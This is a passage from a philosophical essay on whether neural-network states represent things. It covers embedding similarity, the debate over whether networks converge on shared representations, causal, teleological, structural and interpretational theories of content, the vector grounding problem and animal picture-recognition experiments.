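Many computer systems compare things this way. A neural network encodes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Engineers measure how alike two inputs are by comparing their embeddings, most often with cosine similarity.

If we picture each embedding as an arrow from the origin, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To calculate it, we multiply the two embeddings entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

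Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a network encodes a photograph as (1, 0) and the banana slice, seen through a camera, as (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The similarity of the photograph to the slice is (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0.6) = 0.8, and the similarity of the slice to the photograph is (0.8 × 1) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.8. The similarity of either one to itself is 1.

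Cosine similarity is thus symmetric, and each item scores highest with itself, so Goodman's argument applies to it directly. The score of 0.8 doesn't show which item is the picture, or whether either is. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with two real photographs, one of red double-decker buses in a British city and one of an old city building with a spire at night. A vision network gives them a similarity of 0.96, although neither is a picture of the other.

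An engineer could replace cosine similarity with a measure that gives different results in the two directions, but the same kind of repair already failed in the ant example. The network's list might also encode that one input shows glossy paper. That would help the system tell a picture from the thing it shows, but only if the system did something with the information other than add it into a single score.

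### Patterns that mirror patterns

A more promising idea is to compare whole patterns of resemblance. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman introduced the term "second-order isomorphism" for a match between the relations among internal states and the relations among things. The states need not resemble the things themselves, as a first-order match would require. The state for a banana should be closer to the state for a lemon than to the state for a fire engine, but it need not be yellow or curved.

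Neuroscientists and computer scientists test for such matches with representational similarity analysis. Suppose one network encodes photographs of a banana, a lemon and a fire engine, and another encodes the names of those objects. The table gives invented distances for each pair.

| Pair | Distance between photographs | Distance between words |
|---|---|---|
| Banana and lemon | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lemon and fire engine | 0.7 | 0.3 |
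| Banana and fire engine | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The numbers differ, but both columns put the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, the highest possible value. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. They took brain scans of 16 people thinking about 180 concepts, calculated the distance between every pair of concepts, and correlated these distances with those in ten language and vision-language models. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, they also shuffled the brain responses so that each concept was matched with the wrong response. All ten models had higher correlations with the unshuffled responses than this chance level.

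There are six ways to pair our three photographs with the three words, and only the correct one keeps the distances in the same order. So a rich enough pattern, unlike a single score, could show which state goes with which thing even if nobody had labelled them. But a match between patterns is still symmetric, so it can't explain why a street map represents the streets while the streets don't represent the map.

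### The claim that networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks become larger and more capable, they measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways, even if one network has seen only images and another only text. In their view, this happens because images and text are both projections of a single underlying world, and the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of it. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

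The comparison between a vision network and a language network used images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision network determined each image's nearest neighbours among the other images, and the language network determined each caption's nearest neighbours among the other captions. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over the whole set. Better language models had higher scores, and so did better vision models.

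Later work supports part of this. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), Zoe Wanying He, Sean Trott and Meenakshi Khosla report that vision and language models share distinctions fine enough to fit human judgments. But several groups have found problems with how Huh and colleagues measured convergence.

One problem is that Huh and colleagues looked for each item's ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 image-caption pairs. In a collection that small, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with larger collections. The score for one vision network and one language network fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of networks that both handled images, or both handled text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so the size of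 the collection can't by itself explain the fall. Koepke and colleagues suggest that when there are more cars to choose from, the nearest neighbour in a vision network is a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in a language network is a caption that mentions the same model of car.

The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1%. So the two kinds of network agree somewhat about broad categories, but much less about which items within a category are most alike. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

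Some measures of similarity also rise with the size of the networks, whether or not the networks have anything in common. Longer embeddings leave more room for chance correlations. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so researchers who report only the best match are more likely to find a high one. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the paired samples to estimate the scores that chance alone would produce. After the correction, the convergence that earlier work had found with measures of overall structure largely disappeared, but the overlap between nearest neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that this overlap reflects agreement on broad categories, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand is again the nearest hundredth.

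Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, defend the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. Koepke and colleagues had found that the trend levels off for recent language models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. When Herbst and colleagues replaced Wikipedia's short, noisy captions with detailed ones written by people, a language model's score on a test of general knowledge still correlated with its match to a vision network (r = 0.66, against 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions). The best matches with these captions exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. But they too looked at ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so their result is compatible with the networks disagreeing about finer detail.

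Gideoni and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement will never go away, because images and captions contain different information. The photographs of the buses and the spire had a similarity of 0.96, but their captions had a similarity of only 0.44. Two captions about a small bird on a branch had a similarity of 0.97, while their photographs scored −0.06.

They also tested whether the match is good enough to use. A common way to build a vision-language model is to connect an existing vision network to an existing language model through an adapter, which people train on images with text. If the patterns matched closely, an adapter trained without any examples of pizza should still link images of pizza to the word, since each network can already handle pizza on its own. But a model with seven billion parameters named the concepts left out of its training in 21.5% of images, compared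 with 87.3% when they were included. A smaller system that only had to choose among descriptions did even worse, at 3.8% compared with 81.0%, which suggests that the larger model's failure was not just a matter of having got out of the habit of using the words.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares models by how their internal states affect what they produce. For each word, the method finds the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The directions in vision and language models mostly line up after a single rotation. Rotating a word's direction from a text-only model and adding it to one region of an image inside a vision-language model changed which object the model named in that region. This is hard to explain unless the two models share a good deal of structure,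 at least for kinds of object with common names.

Even if networks converged completely, that would not settle what their states represent. Two photographs of the same slice are alike because the slice caused both, and neither is a picture of the other. Networks could also be alike for reasons that have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Trained models scored 0.612, but untrained models with random settings scored 0.864, presumably because they had similar designs and received the same text. A high score therefore need not come from learning, although similar designs and shared text do not explain why a language model would match a vision model.

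### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related and not what the parts or relations are like in themselves. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge, because any collection with enough things in it has any structure we like.

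For example, we can give three coins in a drawer the same structure as the banana, the lemon and the fire engine. We define a relation, "drawer-closeness", by stipulating that coins one and two are the closest pair, then two and three, then one and three. This relation is artificial, but we can't object to that if our claim is just that some relation or other produces a match. That claim implies only that there are at least three coins.

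If a system represented whatever its states mirror, representation would be far too common. The states of any network, or the coins in any drawer, would represent every collection of the right size.

The objection does not make the experiments on convergence trivial, because the experimenters choose the relation before they see the results. They use a standard measure of distance between embeddings and pair each image with its own caption. A match can then fail, as it did in the larger collections of Koepke and colleagues. Gröger and colleagues address a related worry by shuffling the pairs to measure how much of a match would appear if the pairing were random.

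But the experimenters supply the relation and the pairing. They know that a caption goes with a certain image because somebody wrote it for that image. For a network's states to be about bananas, something other than the experimenter's choice has to connect them with bananas. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the convergence claim, that without a criterion for what fixes content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. It recommends studying what representations do in the whole system. Philosophers who explain content by structure usually add a similar requirement, that the system itself must use the structure. Drawer-closeness would fail this requirement because nothing in the drawer uses that closeness.

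## What makes an internal state about something

Many philosophers have started from the idea that an internal state is about whatever causes it. On this view, a network's state is about bananas because bananas cause it. Nearly all of these philosophers have had to add something to the idea, and a hypothetical example with dogs shows why.

A neural network consists of many small units, each more or less active depending on the input. Suppose half the images given to a vision network show dogs, and one unit fires, or becomes strongly active, for 90% of the dog images and 10% of the others. Out of 2,000 images, the unit fires for 900 of the 1,000 that show dogs and 100 of the 1,000 that don't. So when it fires, the image is 90% likely to show a dog.

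The correlation that might lead an engineer to call this unit a dog detector is symmetric. When an image shows a dog, the unit is 90% likely to fire, and when the unit fires, the image is 90% likely to show a dog, yet dogs don't represent the unit. The probability of a dog given a firing also depends on the mix of images. If only one image in a hundred showed a dog, that probability would fall to about 8%, even though nothing inside the network had changed.

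If the correlation determines what the unit represents, the unit also can't be wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 images without dogs show wolves, and the unit fires for 45 of them. A firing then makes it 94.5% likely that the image shows a dog or a wolf, so the unit is a better sign of "dog or wolf" than of "dog". If its content is "dog or wolf", it is right about the wolves, although we would like to say that it represents a dog and is wrong each time. We can explain away the other 55 firings by adding a fox to the content, then a sheep in poor light, and so on until no firing counts as a mistake.

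Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it. A theory that can't solve it can't account for misrepresentation, and so can't account for representation in our sense. *The Concept of Representation in ML* treats it as a problem for any theory of representation.

The distality problem is the related question of which cause in a chain an internal state is about. Light from a dog enters a camera, the camera stores a grid of pixels, and the pixels activate the unit. The unit depends more closely on the pixels than on the dog, so we need a reason to say it is about the dog and not the pixels. If the network has only received photographs, the unit could also be about photographs of dogs. This matters for pictures because a system can't use a unit whose content is "dog or photograph of a dog" to tell the two apart, even though the unit is right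 about both.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined 8 basic theories that define content purely in terms of causes and probabilities, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both.

### Information and causes

Fred Dretske gave the best-known account of content as information in 1981. On his account, a signal carries the information that there is a dog only if it is certain that there is one, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. Our unit fails this strict standard, and a signal that met it could never be wrong. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state's content is fixed during a learning period. While a child is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure that only dogs set off the relevant state. If a wolf sets it off later, the state misrepresents the wolf as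 a dog.

Jerry Fodor objected that the learning period has no clear end, and that a wolf walking in during the lessons would also have set off the state. The first objection is weak against many networks, because engineers stop adjusting them at a definite moment. But the objection about the wolf is stronger than it was for the child, because the unit may actually have fired at wolves throughout its training.

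Fodor's own solution, which he called asymmetric dependence, is based on whether one cause's power to set off a state depends on another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to a 1987 book and a 1990 refinement. Wolves set off the child's "dog" state only because dogs do and wolves look like dogs. If dogs stopped setting it off, wolves would stop too, but if the child learned to tell the two animals apart, only wolves would stop. The wolf's power to set off the state therefore depends on the dog's, and not the reverse, so the state is about dogs and misrepresents a wolf when one sets it off.

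The theory also has to account for cases where something other than a dog makes someone think of dogs, but no mistake is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of dogs without believing anything false. Similarly, a typed question could activate a dog unit in a vision-language model.

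The usual objection is that the asymmetry needs an explanation. The child would stop calling wolves dogs because "dog" was what she meant, so it would be circular to explain her meaning by the asymmetry. Fodor replied that it doesn't matter what produces the asymmetry, as long as it exists. That reply may be enough for children, but the asymmetry may not exist in our network. An engineer could retrain the unit to ignore either animal and still fire at the other. Fodor's theory tells us what the unit represents only if one of these changes to the network is smaller than the other. If the unit mainly responds to pointed ears and a long muzzle, the two changes may be about equal.

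### Functions and training

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Ruth Millikan used functions of this kind to explain how a state can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that on theories like hers, called teleosemantic, content depends at least partly on functions. If our unit's function is to respond to dogs, it fails when it fires in response to a wolf, however often that happens.

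Teleological theories have difficulty saying exactly what an internal state's function is. Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them, which in a pond are mostly flies, but they will also snap at a lead pellet. The frogs that natural selection favoured caught flies, but they also caught food and snapped at small dark moving things, so it is unclear which of these the state's function is to detect. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* gives this indeterminacy as the main objection to the theories, because without determinate functions there are no determinate contents.

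Millikan replies that what a state means depends on what uses it. The frog's digestion benefits only if there is food, so the state means something like "food there", and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Karen Neander looked instead at what the detector has the function of responding to. The frog's eye and brain respond to size, darkness and movement, so on her approach the state correctly represents the pellet as small, dark and moving, and the frog's mistake is to eat it. The two approaches can also differ on the wolf. Millikan's suggests that the unit misrepresents the wolf if later stages of the network use it to produce the word "dog". Neander's suggests that the unit is right if training shaped it to respond to pointed ears and a long muzzle, since the wolf has both.

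Whether a network's states have functions depends on whether training can play the role of natural selection. In a simple case, people label each training image. The network guesses a label, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the strength of every connection to reduce that error, repeating this for millions of images. Unlike natural selection, this process involves no competing networks and no offspring. But the connections that drive our unit may well have survived the adjustments because firing at dogs helped the network get labels right. The theories need this kind of explanation, and Nicholas Shea, among others, accepts learning as a source of functions.

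If training gives the unit a function, the training images help determine what the unit represents. If they included wolves labelled "wolf", training tended to reduce the unit's firing at wolves, so we have some reason to call any remaining firings at wolves errors. If they included no wolves, nothing in the unit's history favours "dog" over "dog or wolf". If the people who labelled the images mistook wolves for dogs, training tended to increase the unit's firing at both.

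Photographs raise the same problem. If every dog in a network's training data appeared in a photograph, the training history gives no reason to interpret the network's internal state as being about dogs rather than photographs of dogs. Training would have to include cases in which it matters whether something is a dog or only a photograph of one. Even a large and varied collection of photographs doesn't necessarily include such cases.

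In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance rearranges the molecules there into an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" walks home and talks to Davidson's friends. But it has no history of evolution or learning, so on classical teleosemantic theories none of its states has a function or is about anything. Many people find this absurd. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but allows that they could acquire some as it interacted with the world.

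In a network version of Swampman, a random number generator happens to produce the same connection strengths as our trained network. The two networks would give the same response to every image, but only the trained one would have functions. An ordinary copy of the trained network's file is different, because people copied the original because of what it does. Defenders can reply that history often matters in this way. For example, a piece of paper that looks exactly like a banknote by accident isn't money. This reply is reasonable if we want content to explain why a state exists and what counts as its failing, but it's less convincing if we want content to explain what the network does next, since the accidental network would do the same.

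### Structures that a system uses

Another approach begins with the match between patterns that Shepard and Chipman described. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports that defenders of this approach broadly agree that the system must exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task. They require this partly because of the problem that Newman raised.

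Williams's example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location it knows, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other. The connections between the cells therefore mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network while the rat stands still and use it to find the shortest route to a goal. If the connections mirrored the surroundings poorly, the rat would choose worse routes.

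This explains how using a symmetric match can give it a direction. The rat uses its place cells to find its way through the locations, not the reverse. The idea also fits Briscoe's account of the architect's model.

A single unit has no structure that could match anything, so on this view we have to consider the wider pattern of states it belongs to. Suppose the network has a space of states in which the positions of animals reflect how they differ, and it uses these positions to choose a response. When shown a photograph of a wolf, it puts the wolf in the region for dogs.

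Robert Cummins, who defended a structural theory in 1996, distinguished a representation's content from its target. The content is what the structure fits, which here is a dog. The target is what the system is using the representation to deal with, which here is the animal in the photograph. An error is a mismatch between the two, and the blue photograph of the banana slice is wrong in much the same way.

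The same structure could fit many things, so the task has to determine which one it represents. This makes the theory look like teleosemantics with structural matching added. Shea accepts something like this combination. In his view, functions settle what counts as success, while correlations and structural matches explain how the system achieves it. Treating a wolf as a dog is then an error if it makes the system fail at a task it has the function of performing, and if the mismatch explains the failure.

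A network's states can also match the pattern of one thing only because they match the pattern of another. Williams discusses language models whose states for colour words have a pattern modestly similar to that of the colours themselves. The models might be exploiting only the pattern in how people use colour words, which resembles the pattern of the colours. We can't tell from the match alone which of the two the models represent. Williams takes seriously the possibility that text-only models represent things in the world, but thinks defenders of this view must first identify tasks on which the models' success depends on the world and not only on text.

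William Ramsey made a more general complaint about talk of representation in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He demanded an account of what a state does that makes it a representation, beyond its place in a chain of causes. A rifle's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, but saying that the pin represents the pull tells us nothing about the rifle. Ramsey argued that many supposed representations in brains and networks are like the firing pin, in that they respond to one thing and cause another. Our dog unit may be one of them. If it fires when there is a dog and thereby causes the network to print "dog", describing these causes may be enough to explain it.

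Ramsey thought that maps and models meet his demand, because a system can use them in place of the things they stand for. The resting rat does something like this with its place cells. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski made the difference more precise in 2017 by arguing that in a real structural representation, the degree of similarity must affect the system's success. So we should be able to make the system perform worse by making its internal map less similar to what it represents. Experimenters can investigate this, and Jacqueline Harding has proposed criteria for doing so in language models.

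Ramsey's line between maps and detectors may not be sharp. Alex Morgan has argued that some very simple mechanisms, such as a plant's internal clock, meet the conditions for structural representation. If he is right, structural representation is not unique to minds. But Ramsey's demand still helps distinguish a unit that only reacts to dogs from one that a system can also use to answer questions about a dog that is out of view. Treating a photograph as an image often requires the second kind, since its subject is usually somewhere else.

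### Interpretation and borrowed content

A shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. They contrast it with original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone else's interpretation and which most of them attribute to human thoughts. A common worry about machines is that all their states have only derived intentionality.

Daniel Dennett denied there is a deep difference between the two. In his view, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a reasonable agent with beliefs and goals, an approach he called the intentional stance. If a program sees a wolf and recommends a collar, a lead and a bag of dog biscuits, we predict its recommendations better by assuming it mistakes the wolf for a dog than by assuming it sees "a dog or a wolf". If both assumptions predicted its behaviour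 equally well, Dennett would say there is no further fact about which is correct.

Dennett illustrated this with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. If someone inserts a Panamanian quarter-balboa, which has the same size and weight, the machine's state for "quarter" is wrong. If the owner then moves the machine to Panama because it accepts balboas, the same state is about balboas, and American quarters now cause the errors, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett argued that our intentionality is no more original than the machine's, even though we may feel that only the machine's content depends on someone else. Natural selection, he argued, gave us our functions much as the owners gave the machine its function.

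One objection is that interpreters need beliefs in order to interpret, so if those beliefs also depend on interpreters, there seems to be a regress. Dennett replied that the patterns in behaviour that make the intentional stance work exist whether or not anyone notices them.

Current networks easily meet Dennett's condition in some respects. People predict what a chatbot will write by supposing that it knows what dogs are, and they are often right. They are also sometimes badly wrong, which on this view suggests that the attribution is only partly correct. The condition applies to whole systems, so it does not separately settle what a single unit represents. On this view, the four tests for pictures are very informative. If we could predict a system's behaviour reliably, across many situations, only by supposing that it takes a photograph as a possibly mistaken picture of a particular dog,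 Dennett would see little further question about whether it really does so.

### Consciousness and biology

In 1980, John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside find the answers excellent, but the man doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding or original intentionality, because the man runs the program and has neither. He believed that brains produce intentionality through their biological powers. He allowed that an artificial machine with equivalent powers could have it too, but thought a computer simulation of a brain would lack these powers, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

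The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole room, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the man would then contain a system that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't. This sounds odd but isn't clearly wrong, and neither side has persuaded the other in more than four decades.

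Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici tie original intentionality to conscious experience. On views of this kind, a person who seems to see a dog when looking at a wolf is wrong because her experience presents a dog. The content comes from the experience itself, not from what usually causes it or what evolution selected it for. The unit in our network would therefore have no such content unless experience came with it.

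Mendelovici argues that the rival theories assign the wrong contents. For example, a visual state may track how a banana's surface reflects light of different wavelengths, but the experience presents a plain yellow, not a pattern of reflectance. Adams and Aizawa (2017) observe in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* that her target is, strictly speaking, tracking relations rather than causal ones. So her argument, if it works, also counts against theories that add functions to causes.

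The main objection is that many unconscious states seem to be about things. Nanay's account of pictures, for instance, relies on a visual system that may represent the surface unconsciously. Kriegel replies that unconscious states can have content because of how a suitable interpreter would interpret them. On this view, Nanay's account is still useful, but the unconscious content is borrowed. Networks' states could likewise have borrowed content, but they would have original content only if the networks were conscious, and there is no agreed way to find out whether they are.

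### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, Stevan Harnad restated the worry about borrowed meaning with the example of someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more definitions, and the learner never finds out what any word refers to. Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could escape this circle, and he called this the symbol grounding problem.

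Language models mostly compute with vectors, such as embeddings, rather than the explicit symbols Harnad had in mind. But a vector that reflects only how the word "dog" occurs with other words seems no closer to dogs than a definition is. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) named this version of Harnad's grounding problem and argued that some language models can solve it, even if they were trained only on text.

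Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding". A representation can connect with something in the world (referential grounding), with a sensory or motor representation (sensorimotor), with other words (relational), with what two speakers share in a conversation (communicative), or with a store of facts (epistemic). They argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because the other four connect representations with further representations, which would also need grounding.

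Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor grounding, for example by adding pictures to text, doesn't by itself connect a model to the world. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "dog" with the look of a dog and the feel of its fur. But like a language model, it would have learned only from recordings, without ever encountering a dog. In a later blog post, they write that a model that receives pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

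The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) states two conditions for referential grounding, both taken from teleosemantics. The system's states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the first condition because people who live among dogs wrote the texts about dogs. The causal chain from dogs to the model is long, but so are many of the chains that connect our own thoughts to things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. A language model could be another link in such a chain.

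This comparison is imperfect because someone who learns about uranium from a book already understands "metal", "heavy" and "dangerous", and probably learned some of these words with the help of her senses. A text-only model starts without any such understanding, so it is more like the learner with the Chinese dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a system that depends entirely on other people's contact with the world differs substantially from biological cases. However, their conditions don't require direct contact, and a critic would have to explain why content needs it, not just point out that all the familiar cases include some.

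For the second condition, they appeal mainly to fine-tuning, a further round of training after a model has learned to predict text. In one common method, people rank the model's answers, partly by whether they are true. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and a program adjusts the model so that its answers get higher predicted rankings. Unlike predicting the next word, which is a task about words, giving a true answer about dogs depends on what dogs are like. If certain states survive the adjustments because they help the model give true answers, those states plausibly have a function that involves the world, and a false answer can be a misrepresentation.

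But raters can reward only what seems true to them. If a rater believes that wolves bark as much as dogs do, the adjustments favour saying so. Training might therefore have given the model the function of saying what raters accept rather than what is true. This is the disjunction problem again, with "true" and "true or convincing to a rater" in place of "dog" and "dog or wolf". Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly note that a state can misrepresent often and still have the function of representing accurately, just as prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. But this doesn't tell us which function the ratings gave the model.

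In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Florin Cojocariu (2026) compares a language model with a frog. A frog whose fly detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so flies help determine which detectors survive. When a language model is wrong about flies, the only consequence is that a person who knows about flies marks it down. Cojocariu therefore holds that the model's history is connected to the world through its raters.

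This difference is real, but it may not show that the model's content depends on someone interpreting it. A pupil who learns about uranium from a teacher's corrections depends on the teacher for her connection to uranium, yet her beliefs are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them. Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish how a state got its meaning from whether it has any meaning of its own.

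Cojocariu also argues that any account of grounding is only another description in language, and so never reaches grounding itself. If this argument worked, it would apply to accounts of everything else too. Every account of digestion is a description, yet physiologists can still say correctly what digestion is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, without fine-tuning. A model predicts legal moves in a board game better if it keeps track of the board, so training may select internal states because they do this. This is most plausible for closed domains with strict rules, and less so for a subject like dogs.

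In a comment under their post, Wojciech Kryszak raises the opposite worry, that the conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that regulate a machine's temperature, until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If tuning is enough, these controllers represent things too. One could accept this and say that they represent very little, as Dennett probably would, or add Ramsey's requirement that the system use its state as a stand-in for something. Large networks could still represent things under either response, but the second would require looking inside them to find out.

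Someone could grant that a model's internal states are about dogs and still deny that its sentences mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that sentences get their meaning from certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand language or have minds, or that what a model represents must correspond to human concepts. Its training may have led it to track features we have no words for, so the unit we call a dog detector may be about neither dogs nor wolves.

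Robots may offer a stronger case than chatbots. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent models trained jointly on images, language, movements and the robot's own bodily states. Some internal states in such a model may persist because they help the robot achieve a result in the world. If training also includes failures, an attempt to pick up a cup pictured on a poster would count against the states that led to it. This could give a state the function of responding to cups and not to pictures of cups, which training on photographs alone would not do. But a robot could distinguish cups from pictures of cups without representing the poster as a picture of a cup.

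The table compares the theories. "Current networks" includes vision networks, language models and robots that use them.

| Theory | What makes a state about dogs | Firing at a wolf | Could current networks meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational (Dretske) | It carried the information "dog" during learning | Wrong, if only dogs set it off during learning | Rarely, since training seldom makes a state perfectly reliable |
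| Causal (Fodor) | Other causes depend on dogs as a cause, and not the reverse | Wrong, if wolves set it off only because dogs do | Possibly, but it is unclear which changes to the network count |
| Teleosemantic (Millikan, Neander) | It has the function of responding to dogs, or of guiding a use that needs dogs | Wrong, unless the function covers wolves too | Yes, if training counts as selection, though the function may be indeterminate |
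| Structural (Cummins, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, Shea) | It belongs to a structure that matches dogs and other animals, and the system uses the match | Wrong, if the system is using the state to deal with the wolf | Possibly, but a match alone would not show it |
| Interpretational (Dennett) | Attributing beliefs about dogs predicts the system's behaviour well | Wrong, if "takes it for a dog" predicts best | Yes, to the extent that such predictions succeed |
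| Consciousness or biology (Searle, Kriegel, Mendelovici) | It is conscious, or suitably related to conscious states or to the powers of a brain | Wrong only for a subject that has original content; otherwise at most wrong by our interpretation | No on Searle's view; on the others, only if networks are conscious |

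## Picture experiments with animals

Most theories of content allow that a monkey has states about food and a rat has states about places. Experimenters working with animals can therefore set aside the main doubt about machines, whether they have states about anything, and test whether an animal recognizes a picture as a picture. An animal can't tell us what it sees in a photograph, so experimenters have to infer it from pecks, reaches and looks. Two of the most common results don't support that inference.

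Correct sorting is compatible with independence, because an animal can sort photographs without connecting them to the things they show. In 1964, Herrnstein and Loveland taught pigeons to peck only at photographs that contained a person, and the pigeons also did this with photographs they had never seen. Grabner (2010), in *Influence of Familiarity with a Category on Picture-Object Recognition in Pigeons*, explains how the pigeons could have done so without seeing people in the photographs. Pigeons have huge visual memories, so they could have memorised many photographs and pecked at new ones that looked similar. They could also have learned a combination of colours and shapes that most of the rewarded photographs shared. Other pigeons learned to sort underwater photographs of fish, although they had probably never seen a fish.

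Animals sometimes react to a picture in a way that suits what it shows. Bovet and Vauclair describe a tame marmoset that grabbed at photographs of ants and butterflies and showed fear at a photograph of a cobra. Jumping spiders attacked insects on a television screen and courted other spiders there, and they showed no preference when they could choose between a live insect and its video image. An animal that mistook the picture for the real thing would react this way too. But the reactions don't prove confusion, because people also respond emotionally to pictures that they know to be pictures, as Frohnwieser points out in *Picture-object recognition in a comparative approach* (2013).

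Langbein and colleagues summarise three criteria that the psychologist William Ittelson proposed in 1996 for saying that an animal understands how a picture corresponds to an object. The animal must recognise that the picture looks like the object (perceptual correspondence). It must use the picture in a way that reflects its relation to the object (functional correspondence). It must also recognise that the picture stands for the object and is not the object itself (awareness of representational status).

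Transfer is evidence of perceptual correspondence, and using a photograph to find food would be evidence of functional correspondence. Awareness of representational status is harder to establish, because the animal must both tell the picture from the object and treat the picture as standing for the object. Experimenters often test only whether the animal can tell them apart. The criteria also omit the possibility that a picture may be wrong.

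Bovet and Vauclair's standard for recognition is lower than Ittelson's. They count a picture as recognised when an animal reacts to it as it would to the real thing, either spontaneously or after training. An animal that confuses the picture with the real thing meets this standard, so they could class many experiments as "convincing demonstrations" of picture recognition and still conclude that true equivalence is rare.

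### Baboons and photographs of banana

Parron and colleagues tested 55 baboons that had never seen a picture. They first trained each baboon to choose between a slice of real banana and a pebble by grasping one. They then offered three new pairs, each twice: a real banana slice and a photograph of a slice, the photograph of a slice and a real pebble, and the photograph of a slice and a photograph of a pebble.

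When no real banana was available, the baboons preferred the photograph of a banana and often ate the photograph. When a real slice of banana was next to the photograph, they correctly chose the slice.

The baboons could tell the photograph from the fruit, but many of them still treated the photograph as food. Parron and colleagues suggest that they took it for a poor example of a banana. Similarly, a shopper who prefers a fresh banana to a bruised one may still buy the bruised one if it is the only one left. She can tell the two apart without thinking that the bruised banana is a picture of the fresh one.

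Hribar, Sonesson and Call (2014) note in *From sign to action* that an animal may treat two things differently just because one is a more typical member of their shared category. It may also prefer the real thing because it offers more to perceive, such as depth or smell. Neither explanation requires the animal to connect the two as picture and subject. The baboons also complicate the definition of confusion, because they told picture and object apart, though they apparently noticed a difference in quality.

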